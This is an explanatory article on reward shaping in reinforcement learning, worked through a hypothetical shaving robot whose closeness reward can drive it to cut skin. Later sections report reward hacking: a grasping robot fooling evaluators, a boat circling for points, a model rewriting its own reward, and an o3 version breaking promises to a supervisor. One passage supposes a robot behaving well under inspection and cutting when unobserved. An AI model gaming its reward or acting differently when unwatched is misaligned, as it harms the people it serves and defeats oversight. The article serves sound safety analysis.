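# Reward shaping and the risk of driving a learning robot into harm, with a shaving robot as the example

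## A shaving robot that learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that makes the total reward large. Engineers use this method when they can recognise a good result but cannot write down the movements that produce it, which happens often in robotics. Reward for the finished result may come too rarely for a machine to learn from it, so designers add extra reward for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also lead a robot to hurt someone if the extra reward keeps favouring getting closer or moving faster past the point where that becomes dangerous.

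A robot that shaves a man's face illustrates the problem clearly, because a closer shave is better until the blade cuts him. The robot is hypothetical, and its numbers are chosen for convenience. *Dangerous teleoperation* (Ackerman, 2020) reports a real case in which a remotely operated robot used a straight razor on a roboticist's face.

### Height, strokes and stubble

The robot holds one blade, and the most important quantity is the blade's height h, the distance in millimetres from the cutting edge to the skin. A stroke at height h leaves stubble of that length. At h = 2 it leaves 2 mm, and at h = 0.1 it leaves 0.1 mm, which most men would accept as a clean shave. At h = 0 the edge rests on the skin. When h is negative, the blade cuts into the skin, to a depth of 0.1 mm at h = −0.1.

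In this example, a shave takes 200 strokes, and each stroke covers its own patch of face. The number of strokes is realistic. *Insights into shaving and its impact on skin*, a 2012 review by Cowley and Vanoosthuyze, researchers at the razor maker Gillette, gives a typical range of 30 to 700, and Gillette's *Razor Technology* page gives an average of 170. The separate patches are less realistic, since about 120 of those 170 strokes go over skin the razor has already passed.

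Before each stroke the robot picks a height to aim for. The man may swallow or turn his head before the blade arrives, so the height it aims for and the height it gets can differ:

h = a − m

Here a is the height the robot aims for and m is the distance the skin has moved toward the blade. If the robot aims for 0.3 mm and the skin moves 0.4 mm toward the blade, then h = −0.1 and the man bleeds.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

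The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on, including the face, is its environment. The state is whatever about the current situation affects what happens next, such as which patch the blade is over, how far away the skin is, and whether the man is about to speak. An action is anything the agent can do at a step, which here means choosing a value for a. A policy is the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. An engineer can write a policy by hand, such as "always aim at 0.5 mm", while a learned policy comes from training.

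Much of the theory assumes that the agent observes the state completely. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, treats this as a simplification and also describes the more general case, in which observations are partial or noisy. Shaving is an example of the general case, because a distance sensor may measure where the skin is now but cannot show that the person will swallow half a second later.

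One complete shave is an episode, with 200 steps and 200 rewards, most of which may be zero. Training does not aim at the largest single reward. It aims at the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ¹⁹⁹r₂₀₀

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by getting there sooner. In a shave of 200 strokes, a reward of 1 on the last stroke is worth about 0.14 at the first stroke with γ = 0.99, but only about 0.00004 with γ = 0.95. At the lower setting, how the shave ends has practically no influence on the agent's first strokes. Murphy's rule of thumb is to set γ = 1 − 1/T for an agent that should look about T steps ahead, which gives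 0.995 for 200 strokes. Where the length of the task is fixed, as it is here, the designer can also set γ to 1, which removes the discount.

The agent still has to learn which heights earn reward through exploration, that is, by trying actions whose results are uncertain. The simplest scheme usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but takes a random one with a small probability ε (epsilon). At ε = 0.1, about 20 of the 200 strokes in every shave are random. The random choice ignores how bad an action looks. In a two-action comparison that Murphy reproduces, the inferior action gets 5% of the tries whether the agent's estimates are 4.9 against 5.1 or 1 against 9. Boltzmann exploration instead weights each action by its estimated reward, so it splits the near-tie 45 to 55 and practically never takes the action that looks far worse. But it can only avoid actions that already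 look bad, and the agent has no estimate of how much a cut reduces its reward until after the first cut.

### Why designers pay for progress

The obvious choice is to reward a shaving robot for a good shave. Suppose it receives 1 after the last stroke if every patch has stubble of 0.2 mm or less and the man has no cuts, and 0 otherwise. This is the task reward, the reward for the outcome itself before anyone adds shaping. It is very hard to get by accident. If strokes succeed or fail independently, a robot that gets 95 strokes in 100 right completes a perfect shave about once in 28,500 attempts. Every other attempt scores 0, so the score doesn't distinguish a shave with one bad stroke from one that went wrong throughout.

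A reward like this is sparse. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) formally defines a reward as sparse if the fraction of all possible transitions between states that give more than the usual base amount is above zero but far below one. A dense reward gives the agent feedback it can learn from at most steps. The paper cautions that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is.

Experiments support this caution. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video-generating models on puzzles with a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. On mazes, a thousand training steps raised the success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The kind of reward was the same, but the model rarely solved FlowFree before training, so it had few successes to learn from. *Tev* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a set of 192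 attempts by software agents that all scored zero at the end. The training method learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it could learn nothing from equal scores.

The usual fix is partial credit. *T1* (2026), also about software agents, replaces a solved-or-not score with a count of the checks an attempt passes, so one failed attempt can score higher than another. In robotics, partial credit is often based on distance. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) compares an older learning method with a new one on reaching tasks for a robot arm. The older method did much worse under a sparse reward. When the researchers retrained it with a reward equal to the negative of the distance between arm and target, the gap became 3.6 times smaller, with performance still measured on the original task.

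For the shaving robot, the same recipe gives a closeness reward, which rises as the cutting edge gets nearer to the skin. In its simplest form, the reward after each stroke is −h, so a stroke at 2 mm gets −2 and one at 0.5 mm gets −0.5. The robot can now learn from every stroke, even in a failed shave, and can work its way down from 2 mm without first achieving a perfect result by chance.

Shaping is not always necessary. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation, and the version without graded rewards learned more slowly but performed just as well by the end. Slower learning is tolerable when a failed attempt only wastes some instrument time. Designers of a robot that practises on faces have much more reason to want fewer attempts, so they will be more tempted to use shaping, even though a mistake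 in it would do more damage there.

The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that distance-based rewards can bias the learned policy toward inferior strategies or trap it in one that is better only than similar strategies. Murphy gives the example of a soccer player who earns a small extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it, let go and touch it again. A special form of shaping, called potential-based shaping, avoids this problem, but a plain reward for closeness is not potential-based.

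### The wish, the two rewards and the policy

People who discuss such a robot often use "the goal" to mean any of several things, each of which can be wrong while the others are right. The first is what the man being shaved wants, which is short stubble, no cuts, and a face that does not sting afterwards. Cowley and Vanoosthuyze report, from unpublished company data, that "does not nick or cut" is the top priority of men who shave with a razor, ahead of closeness. The task reward is someone's attempt to turn what the man wants into a number. The shaping reward is another number, which a designer adds to help the robot learn. The policy is what training produces from these two rewards.

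The task reward above, for instance, covers stubble and cuts but leaves out comfort. Skin can be damaged without a visible cut. *Development of a novel in vitro strategy* reports that a disposable razor drawn once across dry laboratory-grown skin had cellular material on its blades. A robot that scraped a whole face this way would still receive the full reward. *Reward Function Design*, a guide for AI safety researchers, uses the term outer misalignment for a reward that encourages behaviour its programmer did not want. Writing the reward more carefully helps, but may not fully solve the problem. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that for some tasks no reward of the standard kind, which depends only on the current state and action, can express what the designer wants.

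Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who studies reward design, separates the task reward, which he calls the environmental reward, from any shaping added later. His 2024 lecture slides show what happens when a designer mixes the two. The designer wants an agent to reach a goal square on a grid, and gives a reward of 0 for each move toward it and −1 for every other move. The total reward then counts wrong moves, so the agent's task becomes to make as few of them as possible. The difference between this task and reaching the goal may not show until someone moves the goal or the designer turns out to have been mistaken about which moves lead there.

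The damage from such a mixture can be out of proportion to the error. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) construct a world with three states. The agent waits a long time in the first, where the reward is 0, then passes through the second, where it is −1, to reach the third, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the first. The second state is only a means, but suppose the designer gives it a small positive reward, M/20. If M is 100 and the wait is a thousand steps, a full circuit now earns 105, or about 0.1 per step, while an agent that stays in the second state earns 5 per step. So the agent stays there, and by the true reward it loses 1 at every step, the worst result possible in that world. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this small example, though they expect the problem to be common where the end is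 hard to revisit and the means is easy to linger in. A blade near the skin is also only a means, since nobody wants it there for its own sake.

The policy can fail even when the reward is correct. The FlowFree models, for example, learned almost nothing from a correct reward. A good reward is therefore no evidence of a good policy, and good behavior so far is only weak evidence that the reward was sound.

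### What makes shaving a hard case

In shaving, the best outcome is very close to the worst. A height of 0.1 mm is about the best the robot can do, and 0.2 mm lower it cuts the skin. In many other tasks, an agent that misses the best outcome by a little loses only a little. These numbers are simplified, but real razors have the same problem. *The biomechanics of blade shaving* (2016) calls shaving a "technical contradiction" because many of the things that make a razor remove hair better also make it damage the skin more.

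The two kinds of error also differ in whether the robot can correct them. It can go back over a patch it left too long, but it can't undo a cut. Trial and error is suitable only when the learner, and whoever it is working on, can recover from the errors. Conscious Entities' *rules for robots* (2016), a blog post about a paper on AI safety problems, repeats the paper's example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

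Finally, the skin gives way under the blade even if the man keeps his head perfectly steady. Cowley and Vanoosthuyze report that beard hair is roughly a thousand times stiffer than skin, so a blade that catches a hair drags it through the soft tissue around it. The pressure of a multi-blade razor also makes the skin bulge up between the blades. People apply forces from about 0.5 to 4 newtons, and the skin varies across the same face, being rougher on the neck than on the cheek. When 32 men shaved for three weeks in a clinical study, the throat and neck had the most nicks. In the notation above, m is never quite zero, and its size depends on the patch of skin, the man and the moment. A robot that aims at 0.1 mm has only that 0.1 mm as a margin for this movement.

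## How a reward for closeness leads to a cut

Training can lead the robot to cut the skin in three ways. The reward for closeness may keep rising as the blade goes below the surface, so that the deepest cut earns the highest total. The reward may be combined with a penalty for cuts, but the total may still be highest at a blade height where some strokes cut. Or the sensor used to calculate the reward may register a better shave than the man is getting.

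### A reward with no stopping point

Under the simple closeness reward −h, a stroke 1 mm below the skin's surface earns +1. An excellent shave, with all 200 strokes 0.1 mm above the skin, totals −20, while 200 strokes at a depth of 1 mm total +200. The formula doesn't change at the skin's surface, where h = 0, and only the reach of the arm limits the total.

A designer who calculated the reward for a few negative heights would see the mistake at once. It is easy to make because "closer is better" is true from 2 mm down to about 0.1 mm, which covers every height anyone wants the robot to use. But the formula also applies this belief to heights the designer never considered. As in the example by Marklund and colleagues, the designer rewarded a means to the goal rather than the goal itself.

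Two quick changes to the reward would still lead to cuts. The first is to stop the reward from rising at the skin, so that every height of zero or less earns 0. The robot still does better by aiming deep, because the stroke then leaves no stubble even if the skin moves away. The second is to make the reward fall on both sides of the skin, as −|h| does. The best aim is then exactly 0, but the skin is as likely to move toward the blade as away from it, so about 100 of the 200 strokes cut.

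*ContactRL* (2025) reports a similar omission in an experiment with a robot that has to make contact with people. When the researchers rewarded the robot only for reaching its target, it exceeded their force limit of 50 newtons in 52% of trial runs. Adding a reward for safe force reduced this to 13% without changing completion time. The hard contacts had therefore not helped the robot, and it made them because the reward gave it no reason to avoid them. A plain closeness reward is worse because it increases with depth.

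### The best height when cuts cost something

Engineers often deal with harm by subtracting reward when it occurs. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems*, describe this as current research practice and give the example of penalising a robot for carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment. For the shaving robot, let each stroke earn a reward of 1 − h and each cut subtract C. The added 1 doesn't change which height is best, because every shave has the same number of strokes.

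The robot aims for height a on every stroke, and the skin moves by m, so that h = a − m as before. Assume that m follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s = 0.1 mm, which puts about two strokes in three within 0.1 mm of the intended height. The blade cuts whenever m is greater than a. The chance of this is Φ(−a/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The average reward per stroke is then

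J(a) = 1 − a − C·Φ(−a/s)

Raising the blade loses closeness at a rate of 1 per millimetre. It also reduces the average penalty, at a rate of (C/s)·φ(a/s), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density. At the best height the two rates are equal, which gives

φ(a/s) = s/C

or, solved for the height,

a = s·√(2 ln(C/(s√(2π))))

With C = 10, a single cut cancels the reward for ten strokes made right at the skin. The best height is where the density equals 0.01, which is 2.715 standard deviations from the mean, or about 0.27 mm. At that height, 0.33% of strokes cut. If the strokes are independent, the chance of at least one cut in a shave of 200 strokes is 1 − (1 − 0.0033)²⁰⁰, or about 48%.

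More training will not reduce this figure, because a blade height of 0.27 mm maximizes this reward. Raising the blade from 0.26 to 0.27 mm loses 0.010 in closeness but saves 0.012 in penalties, so the total reward rises. Raising it again to 0.28 mm loses another 0.010 but saves only 0.009, so the total falls. The man does not get a clean shave either, because only about 24% of strokes leave 0.2 mm of stubble or less, the limit in the task reward described earlier.

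The formula fails in two cases, and in both the reward again has no stopping point. If C is below about 0.25, the equation has no solution, and the average reward keeps rising as the robot aims closer to the skin and then below it, as though there were no penalty. The formula also assumes that the robot never aims below the skin. The penalty for a cut is fixed, while the closeness reward keeps rising with depth, so with C = 10 a cut more than about 9.7 mm deep scores higher than the most careful stroke. A designer could prevent this by making the penalty grow with depth.

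### Why not just use a larger penalty?

A competent designer, one might object, would simply make C much larger. The arithmetic partly supports this:

| Cost of a cut, C | Best height | Strokes that cut | Shaves with a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 mm | 0.33% | about 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 0.35 mm | 0.027% | 1 in 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 mm | 0.0023% | 1 in 215 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 mm | 0.0002% | 1 in 2,400 |

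Increasing C from 10 to 1,000 raises the blade by only 0.14 mm, but in a barbershop with 20 customers a day, it reduces the number of customers cut from nine or ten a day to about one every eleven days. The higher blade leaves a rougher shave, and no value of C eliminates cuts entirely. These figures assume that s is 0.1 mm.

Enough reward can outweigh even a large penalty. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that follows a person and receives up to 50 for good tracking and −200 for coming too close to an obstacle. The paper calls the penalty an "absolute safety override", but on those two numbers alone, a move that gains the full 50 is worth making whenever the risk of the penalty is below one in four.

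The table also assumes that training finds the best height, which becomes harder as C grows. At 0.41 mm, the robot cuts the skin about once in 43,000 strokes. Between cuts it receives only the closeness reward, which favours going lower, so it could practise for a long time without receiving the penalty meant to stop it from going too low.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes policies trained to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The researchers raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and trained ten policies from scratch. The smallest gap between robot and obstacle was 9.9 mm, indistinguishable from the gap under the original penalty. A penalty affects training only when a collision happens, so raising it does little for a policy that has already stopped colliding, which may explain the result. The researchers tested only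 one other increase, to 10. They do not rule out that a larger penalty would work, but they warn that it might overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal.

The opposite failure is a robot that will not approach at all. A robot early in training cuts often, and with C = 1,000, one that cuts on more than about 3% of its close strokes scores better by holding the blade 30 mm from the face. It may then settle there and never learn to shave. *Trajectory First* (2025) deliberately produced this behaviour by greatly increasing the collision penalty in a task where a robot had to press a button. Policies trained with Domino, an existing method, never touched the button. The paper's own method first searched for good trajectories and started training from those, and all its policies pressed the button despite the penalty. Excessive caution can therefore be a failure of search, which a better training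 method may fix. *ContactRL* also found overly conservative motion when the reward gave safety too much weight. Its best mix of rewards avoided this and kept the median peak force below 10 newtons, but the force still exceeded the 50-newton limit in 0.2% of runs.

Choosing C therefore takes more than picking a big number. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. A penalty sets how much performance must improve to offset a given amount of harm, but it doesn't directly set how much harm occurs. If the designer wants at most one shave in 10,000 to include a cut, the formula gives C ≈ 39,000, but only because the example supplies s and a simple equation. Designers of real systems usually have to guess a value, train, measure the result and guess again. In one example that Ramirez and colleagues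 reproduce, finding a penalty that would remove half of a neural network's parameters took seven full training runs. For a shaving robot, each run would also need hundreds or thousands of shaves to estimate how often it cuts.

In some problems, no penalty weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a set limit. With a penalty of c·sin x, any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which exceeds the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which is far more cautious than necessary. No choice of c gives the right answer, which lies between the two. The shaving example is easier because, above the skin, every increase in C raises the blade a little.

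Weakening a penalty can look like routine tuning. If a designer lowers the cut penalty C from 1,000 to 100 because customers want a closer shave, cuts become about eleven times as common, but the reward doesn't specify how many cuts are acceptable, so there is no limit to check the increase against.

There is little reason to expect designers to get C right the first time, and on a shaving robot, a value that is too low leads to cuts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight papers on self-driving cars whose authors described how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had used some form of trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car learned a policy they found satisfactory. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites earlier research showing that practitioners also struggle to design rewards for a toy problem called Hungry-Thirsty.

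Finally, a penalty covers only the harms that someone thought to include. This robot would receive no penalty for the scraped skin described earlier, however large C is. Lambert and colleagues add that it is difficult to foresee which action in a sequence will be the crucial one. The penalty comes when the blade cuts, but the mistake may have been to start the stroke just as the man was about to speak.

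### When the reading improves and the shave does not

So far the reward has depended on the true height, but a real robot gets its reward from a sensor or a person watching. Training then favours any behaviour that improves the sensor's reading or the person's judgement, even if it improves nothing else.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a project with DeepMind, describes a well-known case. The researchers showed a person pairs of short video clips of a robot and asked which clip came closer to the goal. A program inferred a reward from the answers, and the robot trained on that reward. This worked well for some tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour. But a robot that had to grasp objects learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The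 evaluators could not judge depth from that angle. Once they noticed the trick, the researchers were able to solve what OpenAI called "this particular problem" by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

A shaving robot would have similar opportunities. Suppose its reward comes from a small camera that measures visible stubble. Lather on the cheek hides hairs, and pressing hard may flatten them against the skin. Either would lower the stubble reading without removing a hair, and pressing hard would also irritate the skin.

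The penalty for cuts also depends on a sensor. Suppose the robot checks for blood right after each stroke and misses cuts that take a few seconds to bleed. If it detects one cut in ten, a penalty of 1,000 has the same average effect as a penalty of 100 with perfect detection. The best height drops from 0.41 to 0.35 mm, and the share of shaves with a cut rises from one in 215 to one in 19. The recorded rate would be much lower, because nine cuts in ten would go undetected. The problem is worse if the robot can influence the detection rate, for example by choosing angles from which the camera sees less of the neck, because hiding a cut then avoids the same penalty as not making one.

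### Does the robot have to want the reward?

Another objection is to the idea of a "best policy". The calculation finds the height that earns the most reward, but a trained robot may not be trying to earn reward at all. The main statement of this view is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He thinks training will not generally produce such agents.

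Turner reasons that reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it. In one example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The AI's decisions at those moments concern trash and cans, so training strengthens its tendencies to deal with trash. It does not give the AI a desire for button presses, because no such desire was guiding its actions. He also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce an AI that pursues reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as getting the trash into the can. He notes that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the reward its actions receive.

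The people who replied accepted parts of Turner's argument but disputed its strength. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2017 post, argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore tend to favour the policy that pursues reward, unless the reward matches the task perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes would have softened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". He wrote that reward and success usually come together early in training, so an agent could end up wanting either or both. Richard Ngo thought Turner had stated a sound point far too strongly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same subject, cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

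The robot can learn to cut the skin whichever side is right. In REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that Turner's essay covers, the robot's strokes scatter at random around the height a. After each stroke, the training program moves a toward the height just tried if that height earned more than average, and away from it if it earned less. Under the reward −h, lower strokes always earn more, so a drifts down. If the average shift is 0.01 mm per stroke, a robot that starts at 2 mm reaches the skin after about 200 strokes and keeps going at the same rate. With a penalty for cuts, the drift stops where the gain from closeness balances the added penalties, which is the height that solves φ(a/s) = s/C. The robot doesn't need any notion of reward for this to happen. But the objection does mean we can't assume that every trained policy will reach the best height, since training can stop early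 or get stuck.

The debate over whether a robot seeks reward matters more for faults in the sensor. The grasping robot did not need to know that anyone was watching. Putting its gripper in the right place won approval, so training made that position more common. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, make the same point about software, where a model can learn to skip difficult tests out of narrow habit without reasoning about reward. If a robot acts only from such habits, its designer can look for the faults it has happened to find and repair them. A robot that sought reward could look for new faults, including ones that never came up in training.

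In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that nearly all the cheating people have seen in language models is of the first kind. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model could rewrite its own reward and did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward before this kind of training begins. One reader replied that the distinction would rarely change his plans. Another answered that protecting the reward mechanism matters much more with a true reward optimizer.

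More recent evidence suggests that training can make some models more responsive to what they think earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grading program rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These versions had not yet had safety training, and the test does not distinguish a model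 that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else.

This finding could apply to a shaving robot that runs on a large language model, but not to a small network that only maps sensor readings to blade heights, because such a network has no representation of a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Such a robot could give a hundred careful shaves under inspection and still press harder, or cut out of the camera's view, once it inferred that nobody was checking.

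## What the reward-shaping guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Potential-based shaping is the best-known kind of extra reward that is mathematically guaranteed not to change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, after early experiments in which agents learned to collect reward for progress without finishing the task.

### Agents that went in circles

In the most famous of these experiments, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. As Marklund and colleagues retell it, the agent earned reward for moving closer to the goal and learned to circle it indefinitely without arriving. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, instead attributes the circling to a reward for staying upright that outweighed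 the reward for reaching the goal. In both accounts, the agent earned more reward by circling than by finishing.

Murphy's soccer player, which earned reward for touching the ball, failed in a similar way. It stood beside the ball and vibrated (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*).

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports a later case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers added no shaping of their own. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

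In all three cases the agent could earn the same reward repeatedly. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the early failures occurred because the agent received a reward for entering some area and no penalty for leaving it, so it could collect more reward by revisiting that area many times.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell made leaving cost something. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from a state s to a state s′ earns an extra reward of

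F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns reward, and moving back costs it. They proved that any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse.

The proof consists of adding up the extra reward along a path. Over three steps, with each step discounted in the usual way, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

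The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens on a path of any length. If U is the return from the task reward alone, the return with shaping after n steps is

U + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The last term depends only on where the agent starts, so the agent's actions can't change it. The middle term depends on where the agent ends up. In a task that never ends, this term shrinks toward zero because γⁿ does, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that always ends in the same state, the potential there is the same for every policy. In both cases, one policy can beat another only by having a higher U.

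The same argument works from any state along the way. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

### From 3 mm to 1 mm and back

For the shaving robot, the obvious potential is Φ = −h, which rises as the blade gets closer to the skin. Suppose the robot moves the blade from 3 mm to 1 mm and back again. If the designer rewards only approach, the robot gets +2 on the way in and 0 on the way out, so it can collect 200 from a hundred round trips without cutting any hair. This reward has the same flaw as the one in the bicycle example. With potential-based shaping and γ = 1, the robot gets +2 on the way in and −2 on the way out, for a total of 0.

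With γ = 0.99, the way in earns 2.01 and the way out loses 1.97, for a discounted total of about 0.06. A robot that holds the blade at 3 mm for two steps also earns about 0.06, so it still gains nothing by going back and forth.

Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount and pay Φ(s′) − Φ(s). For an agent that discounts its rewards, this is not quite the same thing:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

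The part in square brackets is the harmless shaping reward. With Φ = −h and γ = 0.99, the remainder is −0.01h′, where h′ is the new height. This is the plain closeness reward at a hundredth of its strength. It does not cancel, and it keeps increasing as the blade goes deeper below the skin. Whether such a small term matters depends on the task reward, but the theorem no longer rules out harm from it.

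The cancellation also limits how much the robot can learn from shaping. Suppose γ = 1 and the blade starts 30 mm from the face. A shave with all 200 strokes at 0.1 mm earns 29.9 in shaping reward. So does a shave with 199 strokes at 2 mm and the last at 0.1 mm, because only the first and last heights count. The task reward still has to distinguish the good shave from the bad one. Shaping adds early feedback about which direction leads to the face. A designer who wanted feedback on the shave itself could use the number of finished patches as the potential.

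### Is this the only safe form?

Textbook summaries often call the potential-based form "necessary" as well as sufficient. It is necessary only in the sense that, as Parr puts it, any shaping reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one task. A designer who knows nothing about the task therefore has no other safe choice, but one who knows the task may have many.

The reward 1 − h from the previous section adds a bonus of 1 to every stroke. With γ = 1, this bonus is not potential-based shaping for any potential that depends only on height, because the robot would earn a net bonus on every round trip back to the same height. The bonus is harmless only because the number of strokes is fixed. If the robot could decide when to stop, the bonus would reward it for continuing to shave a finished face.

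*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that in any non-trivial environment some shaping rewards preserve the best policies without having the potential-based form their earlier methods relied on. So a closeness reward of another form isn't automatically wrong, but its designer has to show that it preserves the best policies for that task.

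### A potential is a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) gives another way to understand the guarantee. Many learning programs keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping, and the other receives none but starts with Q-values that are higher by the potential of each state. Given the same experiences, the two make identical changes to their tables.

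A single step shows why. Suppose γ = 1, the task reward is 0, and the robot moves from 3 mm to 1 mm. The shaped learner starts with every estimate at 0 and receives a shaping reward of 2, so its estimate for 3 mm was too low by 2. The other learner starts with estimates of −3 at 3 mm and −1 at 1 mm. It receives no reward, but its estimate for 1 mm is 2 higher than its estimate for 3 mm, so its estimate for 3 mm was also too low by 2.

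Wiewiora also proved that the two learners choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state. Both exploration schemes described earlier, occasional random actions and Boltzmann exploration, meet this condition.

The guarantee makes sense because a potential is a starting guess about how good each state is, and with enough experience a learner can correct any starting guess. But the guess Φ = −h gives a blade 1 mm above the skin a score of −1 and a blade 1 mm below it a score of +1. The robot therefore starts out rating cuts above close shaves, and it can correct that only by cutting someone. A potential that drops steeply once the blade goes below the skin would be a much better guess, and the guarantee would still hold.

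The theorem does not help the designer choose between potentials. Parr points out that a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, though he regards the damage as limited because the best policy stays the same. That is reasonable for a program that practises in simulation, but the damage also includes injuries when a robot practises on people's faces before it has finished learning.

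Even a sensible potential may not speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind sped up learning only marginally. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, so giving one the wrong weight did less harm. According to the same study, robotics has mostly kept to ordinary shaping, although Parr's slides credit the 1999 paper with changing how everybody does shaping.

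### Faults in the task reward survive

The theorem compares the shaped reward with the task reward, so it doesn't guarantee a safer robot than the task reward would produce. Suppose the task reward gives a reward of 1 for short stubble and has no penalty for cuts. The best policy is then to aim well below the skin, as it was when the closeness reward stopped rising at the surface. Potential-based shaping preserves this policy, and a well-chosen potential may help the robot find it sooner.

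Shaping also doesn't correct a penalty for cuts that is too small. If the best height under the original reward draws blood in about half of all shaves, as with the penalty of 10 in the previous section, it is still the best height after shaping. The theorem does rule out the shaping itself as the source of the fault, so when something goes wrong, the designer can concentrate on the task reward and the training.

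The original proof also assumes that the agent observes the state, but a shaving robot observes it only partially. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues credit Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) with extending the result to partial observation. In that extension, the potential depends on the agent's beliefs about the state, such as a range of likely positions for the skin, rather than on the state itself.

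### When the session can end in different ways

The proof above left out the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) by assuming that the task never ends or always ends in the same place. Many real tasks can end in different places. Grześ gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first ending gives 100 + 10γ and the second gives 1,000γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent chooses the second ending, even though the shaping has the form that the theorem requires.

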